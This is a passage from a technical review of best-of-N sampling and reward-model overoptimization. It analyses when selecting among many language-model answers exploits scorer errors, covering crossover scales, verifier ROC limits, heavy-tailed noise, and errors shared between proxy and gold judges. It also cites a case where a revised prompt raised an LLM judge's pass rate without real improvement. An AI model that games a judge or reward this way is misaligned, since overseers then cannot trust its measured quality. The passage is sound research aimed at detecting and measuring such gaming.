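With a gap of 1 between the means, the result depends heavily on the difference in spread.

| σw − σc | n* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 259 |
| 0.25 | about 2,981 |
| 0.2 | about 268,000 |

The crossover, like the peak in Gao and colleagues' formula, is very sensitive to small changes in the scorer. For two scorers of the same basic type, one curve could therefore be collapsing at N = 512 while the other is still rising.

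The paper describes n* as a rough crossover scale, and it should not be read as the N with the highest accuracy. Suppose that half the answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The formula gives n* = 2,981. Numerical integration puts the peak near N = 30, at about 74% accuracy, and accuracy is still above 60% at N = 2,981. The peak comes first because accuracy starts to fall while correct answers are still selected more than half the time. The formula also underestimates the N at which correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be selected here, because √(2 log m) overstates the highest score. For 1,000 draws it gives 3.7 standard deviations, whereas the true average is 3.2. The paper reports good agreement between n* and the best N in its synthetic tests, but this example shows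 that the agreement does not hold for all parameters.

#### The test on real answers

The researchers tested the theory on the 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For each pair, they simulated BoN 1,000 times at each N by drawing from the 10,000 stored answers. Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89% of pairs, and most pairs met the full condition for reward hacking.

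For all four reward models with detailed results, accuracy over all problems rose at every doubling from N = 32 to N = 8,192. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. Over the same range, that model's accuracy on the subset of problems where reward hacking occurred fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some fall is expected in a subset defined by reward hacking, but this one was large, and the average over all problems did not show it.

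One explanation is that many crossovers lie beyond the tested range. The paper's average means and variances for the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, on GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, give a crossover n* of about 20. The averages for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on the MATH dataset give roughly 25,000. Both estimates are rough because the averages combine many problems.

The shape of the score distributions may matter too. On GSM8K, most of the reward models gave both correct and wrong answers a longer tail on the low side. Some of the extra spread among wrong answers comes from scores too low to be selected, so a comparison of standard deviations counts this harmless spread as a risk. The study directly tested the four predicted phases only on synthetic, normally distributed scores, where the results matched the theory. The evidence that the phases predict individual real curves is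 therefore weaker.

#### Stopping early without correctness labels

The same theory suggests a way to avoid the decline. The early-stopping method fits two normal distributions to the scores as they arrive, without correctness labels, and treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of correct answers. If the distribution of incorrect answers has a larger spread, the method calculates n* and stops sampling once it has drawn that many answers, with a minimum of 32. The table shows accuracy with a maximum of 8,192 samples.

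| Reward model | All problems, ordinary BoN | All problems, early stopping | Hacking subset, ordinary BoN | Hacking subset, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

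The method saves a fifth to a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it only partly prevents the decline. With the smallest Skywork model, ordinary BoN reached 16.3% on the hacking subset at N = 256, about twice what early stopping achieved at the largest budget. A late estimate of n* could explain part of the difference.

### A limit set by the verifier

As the number of samples grows, accuracy can also approach a limit between 0% and 100%. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, calculate this limit from the verifier's ROC curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of incorrect answers accepted (the false positive rate) as the minimum score for acceptance is lowered. It starts near the origin, where the verifier accepts only the highest-scored answers.

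Let π be the model's accuracy on a question without selection, and let s be the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. If the curve is smooth there and starts at zero, BoN's accuracy converges to

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

The slope measures how much more common the very highest scores are among correct answers than among incorrect ones. For a question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time, the limits are:

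| Slope at the origin | Accuracy as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% |

If the verifier scores some fraction of correct answers above every incorrect one, its ROC curve starts above zero and accuracy converges to 100% as samples increase. Otherwise, if the curve's slope at the origin is finite, the verifier's mistakes keep accuracy below 100% no matter how many samples are drawn, so a plateau can be a real ceiling.

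Accuracy never falls if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope keeps decreasing from left to right. Each higher band of scores then contains a larger proportion of correct answers, so Q rises throughout. Accuracy can fall only if a section of the curve is not concave, and not every such section causes a fall.

The start of the BoN curve depends instead on the area under the verifier's ROC curve, A, which is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Going from one sample to two changes accuracy by π(1 − π)(2A − 1), where π is the single-sample accuracy. With π = 20% and A = 0.9, accuracy rises by 12.8 percentage points. Two verifiers with the same A give the same gain at N = 2, but at larger N one could continue towards 100% accuracy while the other falls back.

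For this reason, Dorner and colleagues conclude that results at small N cannot generally predict results at large N. They prove that for any verifier whose limiting accuracy is below 100%, other verifiers would have almost the same accuracy up to the largest N tested and then converge to 0% or 100%. Gui and colleagues show that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their accuracies at N differ by at most Nδ. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% of answers can therefore change accuracy by no more than one percentage point at N = 100.

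Dorner and colleagues found that, on individual mathematics questions, several verifiers gave nearly identical BoN accuracy up to N = 3 but different accuracy at larger N. Across all of GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small N but did worse at larger N. Their formula predicted BoN accuracy on single questions very closely, but this is a limited test because they estimated the ROC curves from the same answers they used to simulate BoN.

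### Heavy-tailed errors

The regression argument can also fail when the noise is unrelated to quality, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has heavy tails when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* summarizes them as arguing that reward-model errors dominate at high rewards, especially with heavy tails, and that a penalty on KL divergence cannot eliminate the problem.

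Gui and colleagues analyze BoN when gold reward has a fixed maximum. An extremely high score must reflect real quality, a lucky error, or both, and the error's distribution determines which is more likely.

| Distribution of the error | Gold reward as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student's t, Pareto or log-normal (heavy tails) | Returns to the average of unselected answers |

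With normal errors, each additional unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor, so an extreme score is strong evidence of real quality. With Laplace errors, each additional unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so beyond some point a higher score adds no evidence. For example, if 30% of answers are correct, correctness adds 1 to the score, and the Laplace scale is 1, the odds of being correct rise by a factor of at most e, and accuracy levels off at 54%. With heavy tails, one more unit of error barely changes the likelihood of an extreme score, so the score carries almost no information about quality and selection becomes nearly random as N grows. If any N does better than random selection, the best N is therefore finite.

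When errors are heavy-tailed, gold reward can return to its eventual limit very slowly as N grows. In simulations up to N = 512 with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, where a smaller parameter ν means heavier tails, gold reward fell clearly for ν between 2.5 and 6 but was still rising for ν = 30. Both cases are heavy-tailed and have the same eventual limit, so a curve that rises up to N = 512 does not rule out heavy-tailed errors.

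Normally distributed errors can do more damage than heavy-tailed ones if their size depends on answer quality. When the noise is largest for the worst answers, BoN can end up below random selection, whereas independent heavy-tailed noise only brings it back to the average. Gui and colleagues found a clear fall in quality in four of six such simulations. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

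A histogram of proxy scores is not enough to tell these cases apart, because a long upper tail is harmless if it consists mainly of correct answers. Gui and colleagues compared several ways of predicting where a cap on N would improve accuracy, using 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the spread of the highest scores rated 0.36. The correctness of the top-scored answers rated 0.98, only slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy at 0.97. Both successful measures require gold labels, so a team cannot reliably predict a curve's shape from proxy scores alone.

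## Choosing the gold reward

Both the curve and the measures that best predict its shape require gold labels. A gold reward can score many answers incorrectly and still produce a curve with the right shape. The shape becomes misleading when the gold reward's error rate changes with N.

Suppose the gold reward is a pass/fail check that accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the selected answers have true accuracy A, their measured accuracy is

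M = τA + f(1 − A).

As long as τ and f stay constant, measured accuracy peaks at the same N as true accuracy, and every rise and fall is multiplied by τ − f. With τ = 100% and f = 10%, a fall in true accuracy from 60% to 50% is measured as a fall from 64% to 55%. But the check may accept the same wrong answers that the proxy scores highly, in which case selection raises f. If f rises from 10% to 28% during the same fall, measured accuracy is 64% at both ends, and the decline looks like a plateau.

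The number of labels needed also limits the choice of gold reward. A pool of 512 answers for each of 500 prompts contains 256,000 answers, and a curve that uses the whole pool needs a gold label for each one. A design that needs fewer labels puts each prompt's answers in one random order and labels an answer only when its proxy reward is higher than all earlier ones. The k-th answer meets this condition with probability 1/k, so 512 answers need 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512 ≈ 6.8 labels on average, or about 3,400 for all 500 prompts. The resulting curve is noisier because it uses only one ordering per prompt.

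### A larger reward model

A larger reward model estimates human preference, so it works for open-ended tasks with no reference answer. A team usually has enough compute to score the whole pool. Generating and scoring 256,000 answers would take about 14 GPU hours at the rate Coste and colleagues achieved with fairly small models.

The main weakness of a gold model is that it may have learned the same shortcuts as the proxy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research indicating that reward models tend to favor longer responses. If selection makes responses longer, gold reward can keep rising after people would stop seeing improvement.

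Even a large reward model can make such errors. On the programming problems in Gui and colleagues' study, selecting with Nemotron-340B, a far larger model than most proxies, lowered correctness by 7.6 points between N = 1 and N = 32. The much smaller InternLM2-7B lowered it by 17.1 points. Such failures occurred only in code generation, so a model can be a reasonable gold reward for one task and a poor one for another.

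A team can test a candidate gold model the same way, by using the model to select answers on a task with known correct answers. This test is stricter than the intended use, in which the gold model only scores answers that the proxy selected, so its worst errors matter only if the proxy also ranks those answers highly.

### An exact-answer check

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. This takes almost no compute, even for the whole pool. The comparison measures only whether the final answer is right, and Dorner and colleagues note that flawed reasoning can still reach the correct number. A curve based on exact answers can therefore stay flat while the quality of the explanations falls.

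#### Answer extraction and token limits

The extraction step can also fail. In the earlier train example, "2 hours 25 minutes" is correct, but a program that checks for 145 would mark it wrong, and one that takes the last number in the text would extract 25. Extraction also fails if the model reaches its token limit before writing the final answer. The program then has nothing to extract and usually counts the answer as wrong.

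These failures can become more common as N grows. A proxy that favors long, detailed working will select more answers that run into the limit. Measured accuracy is the share of selected answers with an extractable result, multiplied by the accuracy of those results. In this invented example, measured accuracy falls only because fewer of the selected answers have an extractable result.

| N | Final answer extracted | Correct when extracted | Measured accuracy |
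|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 16 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 512 | 70% | 80% | 56% |

Accuracy among extracted answers is not a safe replacement for measured accuracy. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so the token limit may remove those answers first and make accuracy on the rest look better. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and unextracted answers at every N is more informative. The team can then let the model finish truncated answers, apply a more tolerant extractor and see whether measured accuracy still falls.

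A formatting failure matters to a user whose software needs a fixed format, but it is not evidence of worse reasoning. Very low final accuracy, such as the 1.7% that Yu and colleagues measured on BigBench-Hard, is a good reason to check for formatting failures.

### Unit tests and simulators

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. They check behavior only on those inputs, so some wrong programs pass weak tests. Removing duplicate programs can reduce the computing time needed to run the tests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) ran 80,403 distinct programs for a set of programming-competition problems, using the public tests for selection and the full tests as the gold reward.

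*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied selection with weak tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The selection method drew programs until one passed the original tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems, then determined whether that program was correct. The study had at least 200 programs per problem for each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

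With unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches the share of passing programs that are correct. For many weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

The choice of gold reward changes the shape of this curve. Stroebl and colleagues also built a mathematical model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of problems are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The original tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. From these values, we can calculate three curves for the same selected programs. The last column counts a correct program as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no program as 0.

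| Attempts allowed | Passes the original tests | Correct | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 0.461 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 68.8% | 0.452 |
| No limit | 100% | 71.6% | 0.432 |

If a team used the original tests for both selection and evaluation, measured accuracy would approach 100%, even though true accuracy levels off at about 72%. Net value peaks at two attempts because most problems still unsolved by then are hard, and a program that passes the original tests on a hard problem is more often wrong than right.

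The experiments on real programs gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. The downward-bending curves in the paper show net value. Accuracy cannot fall under this selection method, because it makes another attempt only when no earlier program has passed. Accuracy can fall under BoN, because a later answer can replace a correct one.

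Iyengar reanalyzed these data in 2026 and found that the share of wrong HumanEval programs that pass the original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had reported that passing programs from stronger models are less likely to be wrong. These findings can both be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, and 5% of the wrong ones pass. About 31% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model writes 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and 30% of the wrong ones pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The f in the formula for M is the share of wrong programs that pass, so a team needs to remeasure f whenever the model that writes the programs changes.

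*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, points out that tests can also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ problems because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly due to a comparison function that crashed on large numbers. Programs that exceeded a time limit also failed the extended tests. If a proxy favored slow but correct programs, a strict time limit would make accuracy appear to fall.

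A simulator plays the same role for physical tasks, and it too measures only what its designers modeled. Each evaluation requires a simulation run. In the robotics experiment by Khattar and colleagues, any difference between the simulator and a real robot arm affects both the proxy and the gold reward, so comparing the two rewards would not reveal it.

### A language model as judge

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers by written instructions. It can assess qualities such as clarity that have no exact check, but its grades depend on how it interprets the instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) ran three low-cost LLM judges on 5,003 grading questions, at a cost of about $2 to $20 per judge. At those rates, asking one question about each of 256,000 answers would cost roughly $90 to $1,050.

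Length bias is a particular concern for overoptimization curves. LLM judges favor longer answers more than people do, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, and reward models often have the same bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. If selection makes answers longer, a judge that prefers long answers could hide a decline in quality, and a judge that prefers short ones could show a decline that isn't real. Plotting average answer length against N shows whether this is a risk.

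Judges can also favor their own answers, or those of related or similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that this preference is hard to separate from real differences in quality. The bias may have little effect on a single BoN curve, because all the answers come from one model and a constant bonus shifts every point equally. It is a bigger problem when a team compares curves for different models.

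Optimization can exploit a judge directly. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an LLM judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi's example changed the prompt rather than selecting among samples, but best-of-N could favor the same wording if some samples contained it.

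### Human raters

Human raters come closest to measuring what users want, if they have the time and knowledge to assess the answers, but they are by far the most expensive option. Dubois and colleagues paid roughly 30 cents per comparison. At that rate, labeling all 256,000 answers would cost about $77,000, and labeling only the 3,400 successive leaders about $1,000.

Raters often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater's score with the rounded average of the other raters' scores on six datasets of essays, dialogues and long answers. The scores matched exactly 51% to 73% of the time across the datasets. Random disagreement adds noise to a curve, and with pass/fail labels it also shrinks the curve's rises and falls. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 5 points appears as 4 points on average. A habit that most raters share, such as rewarding confident wording,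 is more serious because selection can favor answers that appeal to it.

### When the proxy and the gold reward share an error

Suppose that the proxy and gold rewards have the following parts:

- Proxy reward = true quality + shared error + the proxy's private error
- Gold reward = true quality + shared error + the gold reward's private error

The parts are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward has variance 3. For each extra point of proxy reward, the average of any other quantity rises by its covariance with the proxy, divided by 3. The gold reward shares two parts with the proxy, so their covariance is 2 and the gold reward rises by 2/3. True quality has a covariance of 1 with the proxy, so it rises by only 1/3.

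| N | Proxy reward | Gold reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

The gold reward doubles the apparent gain at every N. Any error it does not share with the proxy does not affect the averages, because selection does not depend on that error. A noisy but independent gold reward is therefore better for measuring overoptimization than a precise one that shares the proxy's errors.

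The gold curve can also rise while true quality falls. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with true quality, so that worse answers tend to get a larger bonus. True quality plus shared error still has a variance of 2, so the proxy and gold curves are the same as in the table. But the covariance of true quality with the proxy is now 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so true quality falls by 1/6 for each point of proxy reward. At N = 16, true quality averages −0.51 instead of 1.02. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the proxy and gold rewards alone.

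*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this result for groups of judges. Averaging several judges cancels their private errors but leaves the shared error in place. In the example, the average of 100 gold rewards with the same shared error would still rise by 2/3 per point of proxy reward. Judges disagree only because of their private errors, so close agreement does not show that they are right.

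The most extreme case is a team that uses one judge for both selection and evaluation, because the winner's curse then inflates the measured gain directly. Scoring the winner again removes only the errors that change between calls. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, analyze a model in which a fraction ρ of the error variance persists across calls, and the selection score is the average of J calls. The share of the winner's overestimate that remains in a fresh score is

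Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, half of the overestimate remains when selection uses one call, and 80% remains when it uses four. Averaging more calls makes the selection score less noisy, but most of the remaining error is persistent.

### Where shared errors come from

A gold model that shares the proxy's base model is likely to make selection look too successful. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. They selected answers with one reward model and scored those answers with the others. Reward models built on the same pretrained copy as the selecting model gave higher scores than reward models built on a different copy, and the difference persisted at the largest size.

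Shared training data can also correlate the gold reward's errors with those of the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a gold reward but trained it on the same preference data as the proxies. Because this might have correlated their errors, the researchers added a second judge, PaLM 2, which had not been exposed to that data. Shared annotators can cause the same problem even when the examples differ, since both models may learn the annotators' habits.

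A proxy trained on labels from the gold reward, as in the synthetic set-up of Gao and colleagues, can also learn the gold reward's errors.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

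Judges with different designs can share errors as well. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning, with ordinary LLM judges. On the questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

Whether a panel of judges helps depends on the task. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of them. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced acceptance by a quarter.

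### Testing for shared error

The most useful test of a gold reward is to compare it with a second one that works differently. If the first is a reward model, the second could be an exact-answer check on the prompts that allow one. In the first Gaussian example, a second gold reward without the shared error would rise half as fast as the first, which would reveal the exaggerated gain. Real gold rewards use different scales, so a team can compare how often each one scores the answer selected at a given N above the one selected at N = 1. If the two curves separate beyond some N, at least one gold reward has become unreliable there. Agreement between the curves doesn't rule out an error that both gold rewards share.

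A second gold reward also helps measure the size of the proxy's error. Afrin and Shihab show that if a team estimates several judges' errors by subtracting a single gold reward from their scores, noise in that gold reward looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two gold rewards with independent errors solve this problem, because their noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the gold rewards use different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

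Human checks should concentrate on answers selected at high N, because agreement with people on ordinary answers validates a gold reward only for N = 1. Overall agreement can also come from cues that are useless within a pool. On one dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human rating 68.1% of the time, and no automated judge did significantly better. All the answers in a BoN pool usually come from the same model, so that cue could not help to rank them.

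A few hundred checks can be enough to detect a serious problem. In the example at the start of this section, measured accuracy was 64% at both ends of the curve, while true accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. Of the answers the gold check accepted, 94% were correct at the low end and 78% at the high end. If raters examined 200 accepted answers from each end, the 16-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The raters should not know which N an answer came from or what scores it received. They should also examine some rejected answers to find extraction failures and faulty tests.

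## Choosing the range of N and the scale for optimization pressure

A sweep over N can show a decline only if the decline begins before the largest N tested. Rough estimates of the crossover scale n* were about 20 for one real scorer and 25,000 for another, so no single maximum N suits every study.

### How far published sweeps go

The table gives the largest N in five studies, with KL divergence from the standard BoN formula.

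| Study | Largest N | KL (nats) | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | 75 | 3.3 | 1.83 |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 5.2 | 2.29 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* | 10,000 (pool size) | 8.2 | 2.87 |
| Gao and colleagues | 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Raising N from 512 to 8,192 takes 16 times as many samples but multiplies √KL by only 1.24. If gold reward follows the formula of Gao and colleagues, which depends on √KL, the longer sweep reveals only a little more of the curve. For 500 prompts, generating and scoring the answers would take about 230 GPU hours instead of about 14, at the rate Coste and colleagues achieved.

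The extra samples matter much more if the scorer's worst errors are rare. It takes about 3/δ samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one answer from the top fraction δ of the proxy ranking. A sweep to 512 therefore reliably reaches the top 0.6% of answers, and a sweep to 8,192 reaches the top 0.04%. If every answer in the top 0.01% is wrong, BoN returns one of them 5% of the time at N = 512 and 56% at N = 8,192.

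The robotics figure of 3.3 nats applies to a single decision. The robot arm selects a new action sequence every five control steps, so an episode of 200 steps can contain 40 selections. Their divergences add up to as much as 133 nats over the episode. A study of any system that selects repeatedly should therefore report the N per decision and the number of decisions.

### Setting the grid and the stopping rule

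The following procedure fixes the range before anyone sees the results.

1. State the deployment budget, meaning the largest N that users are expected to run. Beirami and colleagues take values below 1,000 as the usual range of interest.
2. Plan to sweep well past that budget. A factor of 16 is a reasonable default, since it adds only four doublings. For a budget of 512, it is enough to pass the peak near N = 1,400 in the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2.
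3. Space the points logarithmically, starting with N = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Fourteen points then cover the range up to 8,192.
4. Continue until ordinary BoN has clearly turned downward or the compute budget runs out.
5. Run the new method over the same range, using the same answers where possible.
6. Limit the conclusion to the range tested.

Small values of N take little compute and can be informative. The robotics grid was 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75, which would miss a peak at N = 2 like the one Gui and colleagues found in code generation. Evenly spaced points would be wasteful at large N, because increasing N from 8,000 to 8,100 has almost no effect on which answers BoN returns.

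The team should define "clearly turned" in advance. One option is to require that gold reward at two consecutive doublings be lower than the best earlier value by more than a stated margin, such as 2 points, and by more than sampling error can explain. A curve that falls from N = 1 also meets this definition. Checking after every extension gives the team several chances to mistake noise for a decline, so it should confirm the decline with newly sampled answers. It should also continue for a few doublings after the turn if it can, because an average over easy and hard prompts can fall and then rise again.

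When a long sweep on all prompts takes too much compute, the team can extend it on a random subset of them. Aouad and colleagues used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, which would take about 59 GPU hours at the same rate. The subset needs its own curve starting at N = 1, because attaching its results to the end of the full curve could make a difference between the two sets of prompts look like a rise or fall.

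### When the baseline never declines

An experiment can show that a method mitigates overoptimization only if the baseline overoptimizes within the tested range of N. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% by N = 512 with ordinary BoN, and a new method produces the same curve. Because the baseline did not decline, the experiment provides no evidence that the new method would prevent a decline. If the new method instead scores 3 points higher at every N, it selects better answers in this range, but its resistance to overoptimization is still untested.

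Yu and colleagues avoided this problem. They ran ordinary BoN on GSM8K with three small reward models, and for all three, accuracy rose and then fell within the range of N they tested. They used the best-performing one for most of their experiments. There was therefore a real decline for the caution method to prevent, at least with reward models of that size.

If the baseline is still rising when the compute budget runs out, the team can add a test with a deliberately worse proxy. Coste and colleagues did this by reversing a quarter of the training labels, and Khattar and colleagues by adding errors to a simulator. Such a test can show that a method counters a particular kind of error, but not that the original proxy has that error, so the team should report the two results separately. Without such a test, the team can still report that, with its proxy, prompts and gold reward, neither method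 declined up to the largest N.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

| Axis | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N | BoN curves with different scorers | Ignores how strongly a method uses the scores |
| Total tokens or compute | Deciding which method is worth its cost | Measures expense, not pressure |
| KL divergence | Different settings of one method | Counts changes unrelated to the proxy |
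| Attained proxy reward | Different methods with the same proxy | Needs measurement, and depends on the score's scale |

A compute axis should include scoring as well as generation. For example, the caution penalty requires two extra network passes per answer, which Yu and colleagues say use compute on the same order as running the reward model. At equal N, caution therefore uses somewhat more compute than ordinary BoN.

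The choice of axis can reverse a comparison between methods. Beirami and colleagues analyze rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one reaches a score threshold. If the threshold admits the top 10% of answers, the method needs 10 draws on average, and its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The next table compares it with BoN, using proxy ranks from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest).

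| Method | Average samples | KL (nats) | Average proxy rank | Selections from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoN, N = 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 9.6% |
| First answer in the top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 10.0% |
| BoN, N = 19 | 19 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 17.4% |

With 10 samples on average, rewind-and-repeat reaches a higher proxy rank than BoN. BoN does better for a given KL divergence, since with N = 19 it matches that rank at a lower divergence. At these settings, BoN also returns an answer from the top 1% nearly twice as often, so a scorer that fails only in the top 1% would do more damage under BoN. Matching methods on average proxy reward removes the largest difference between them, but the share of selections from the top 1% is also worth reporting.

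### Why KL does not compare methods

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence gave clean trends within one optimization method, but they warn against using it to compare methods. KL grows roughly with log N for BoN, but for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

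KL is generally an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. Changes in the model's answers that are unrelated to the reward can raise KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior substantially at a low KL.

For example, a method that draws 64 answers and returns the longest has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats if no two answers tie. This is the same as for BoN at N = 64, because the derivation of the formula works for any ranking. Yet if length is unrelated to the proxy, the average proxy reward does not change. The formula also applies to the caution method, which returns the answer with the highest adjusted score, so plotting against KL instead of N would not show whether that method optimizes the original reward model less strongly.

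Plotting against attained proxy reward would show this, if the axis uses the original reward model's score and not the adjusted one. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, reinforcement learning and BoN looked much more alike than on a KL axis. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same early gain in gold reward, but it eventually reached a higher gold reward peak.

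A few extreme values can dominate the average of raw scores. Average proxy rank avoids this and can be converted into an equivalent N. When ties are rare, BoN has an average rank of N/(N + 1), so a method with average rank r matches BoN at N = r/(1 − r). For example, an average rank of 0.9 corresponds to N = 9.

### The BoN formula as an upper bound

Even for BoN, the standard formula can overstate KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent answers are identical. If a model chooses uniformly among L answers, the true divergence stops growing around N = L, but the formula's value keeps rising. With Gemma 9B and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the divergence at about N = 20.

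Beirami and colleagues propose a correction that uses ε, the model's own probability of writing the selected answer:

KL estimate = (1 − ε)^N · [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] · log([1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε).

A team can calculate ε from the model's token probabilities and average the resulting divergence estimate over many selections. At N = 64, an answer with ε = 1% gives an estimate of 3.17 nats, almost the same as the standard formula, while one with ε = 10% gives 2.29 nats. The estimate closely followed the true divergence in numerical tests. Tens of thousands of random tests also support the conjecture that its average is never too low, but it has not been proved.

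Because the formula is an upper bound, published plots that use it understate how much reward BoN gains per nat. They can also place a peak at too many nats, so on a task with short answers, a peak plotted at 5 nats may actually be at 2.

### Soft best-of-N and other capped methods

With soft best-of-N at a fixed λ, increasing N eventually stops adding optimization pressure. The distribution of returned answers approaches a limit, the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the difference from this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The method itself therefore produces a plateau in a plot against N, so the plateau is little evidence about the scorer.

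We can calculate the cap when the scores are proxy ranks, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For small λ, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution is close to log(1/λ) − 1. The KL divergence of BoN is close to log N − 1 for large N, so the cap is roughly the pressure of BoN at N = 1/λ.

| λ | Highest KL at any N (nats) | Highest average rank | BoN with the same average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | N ≈ 2 |
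| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | N ≈ 9 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | N ≈ 99 |

With λ = 0.1, soft best-of-N never selects more strongly than ordinary best-of-N does at about N = 9, even if it draws 8,192 answers. If ordinary best-of-N begins to decline at N = 100, we should expect a flat curve for the soft method.

#### Bounds on its KL divergence

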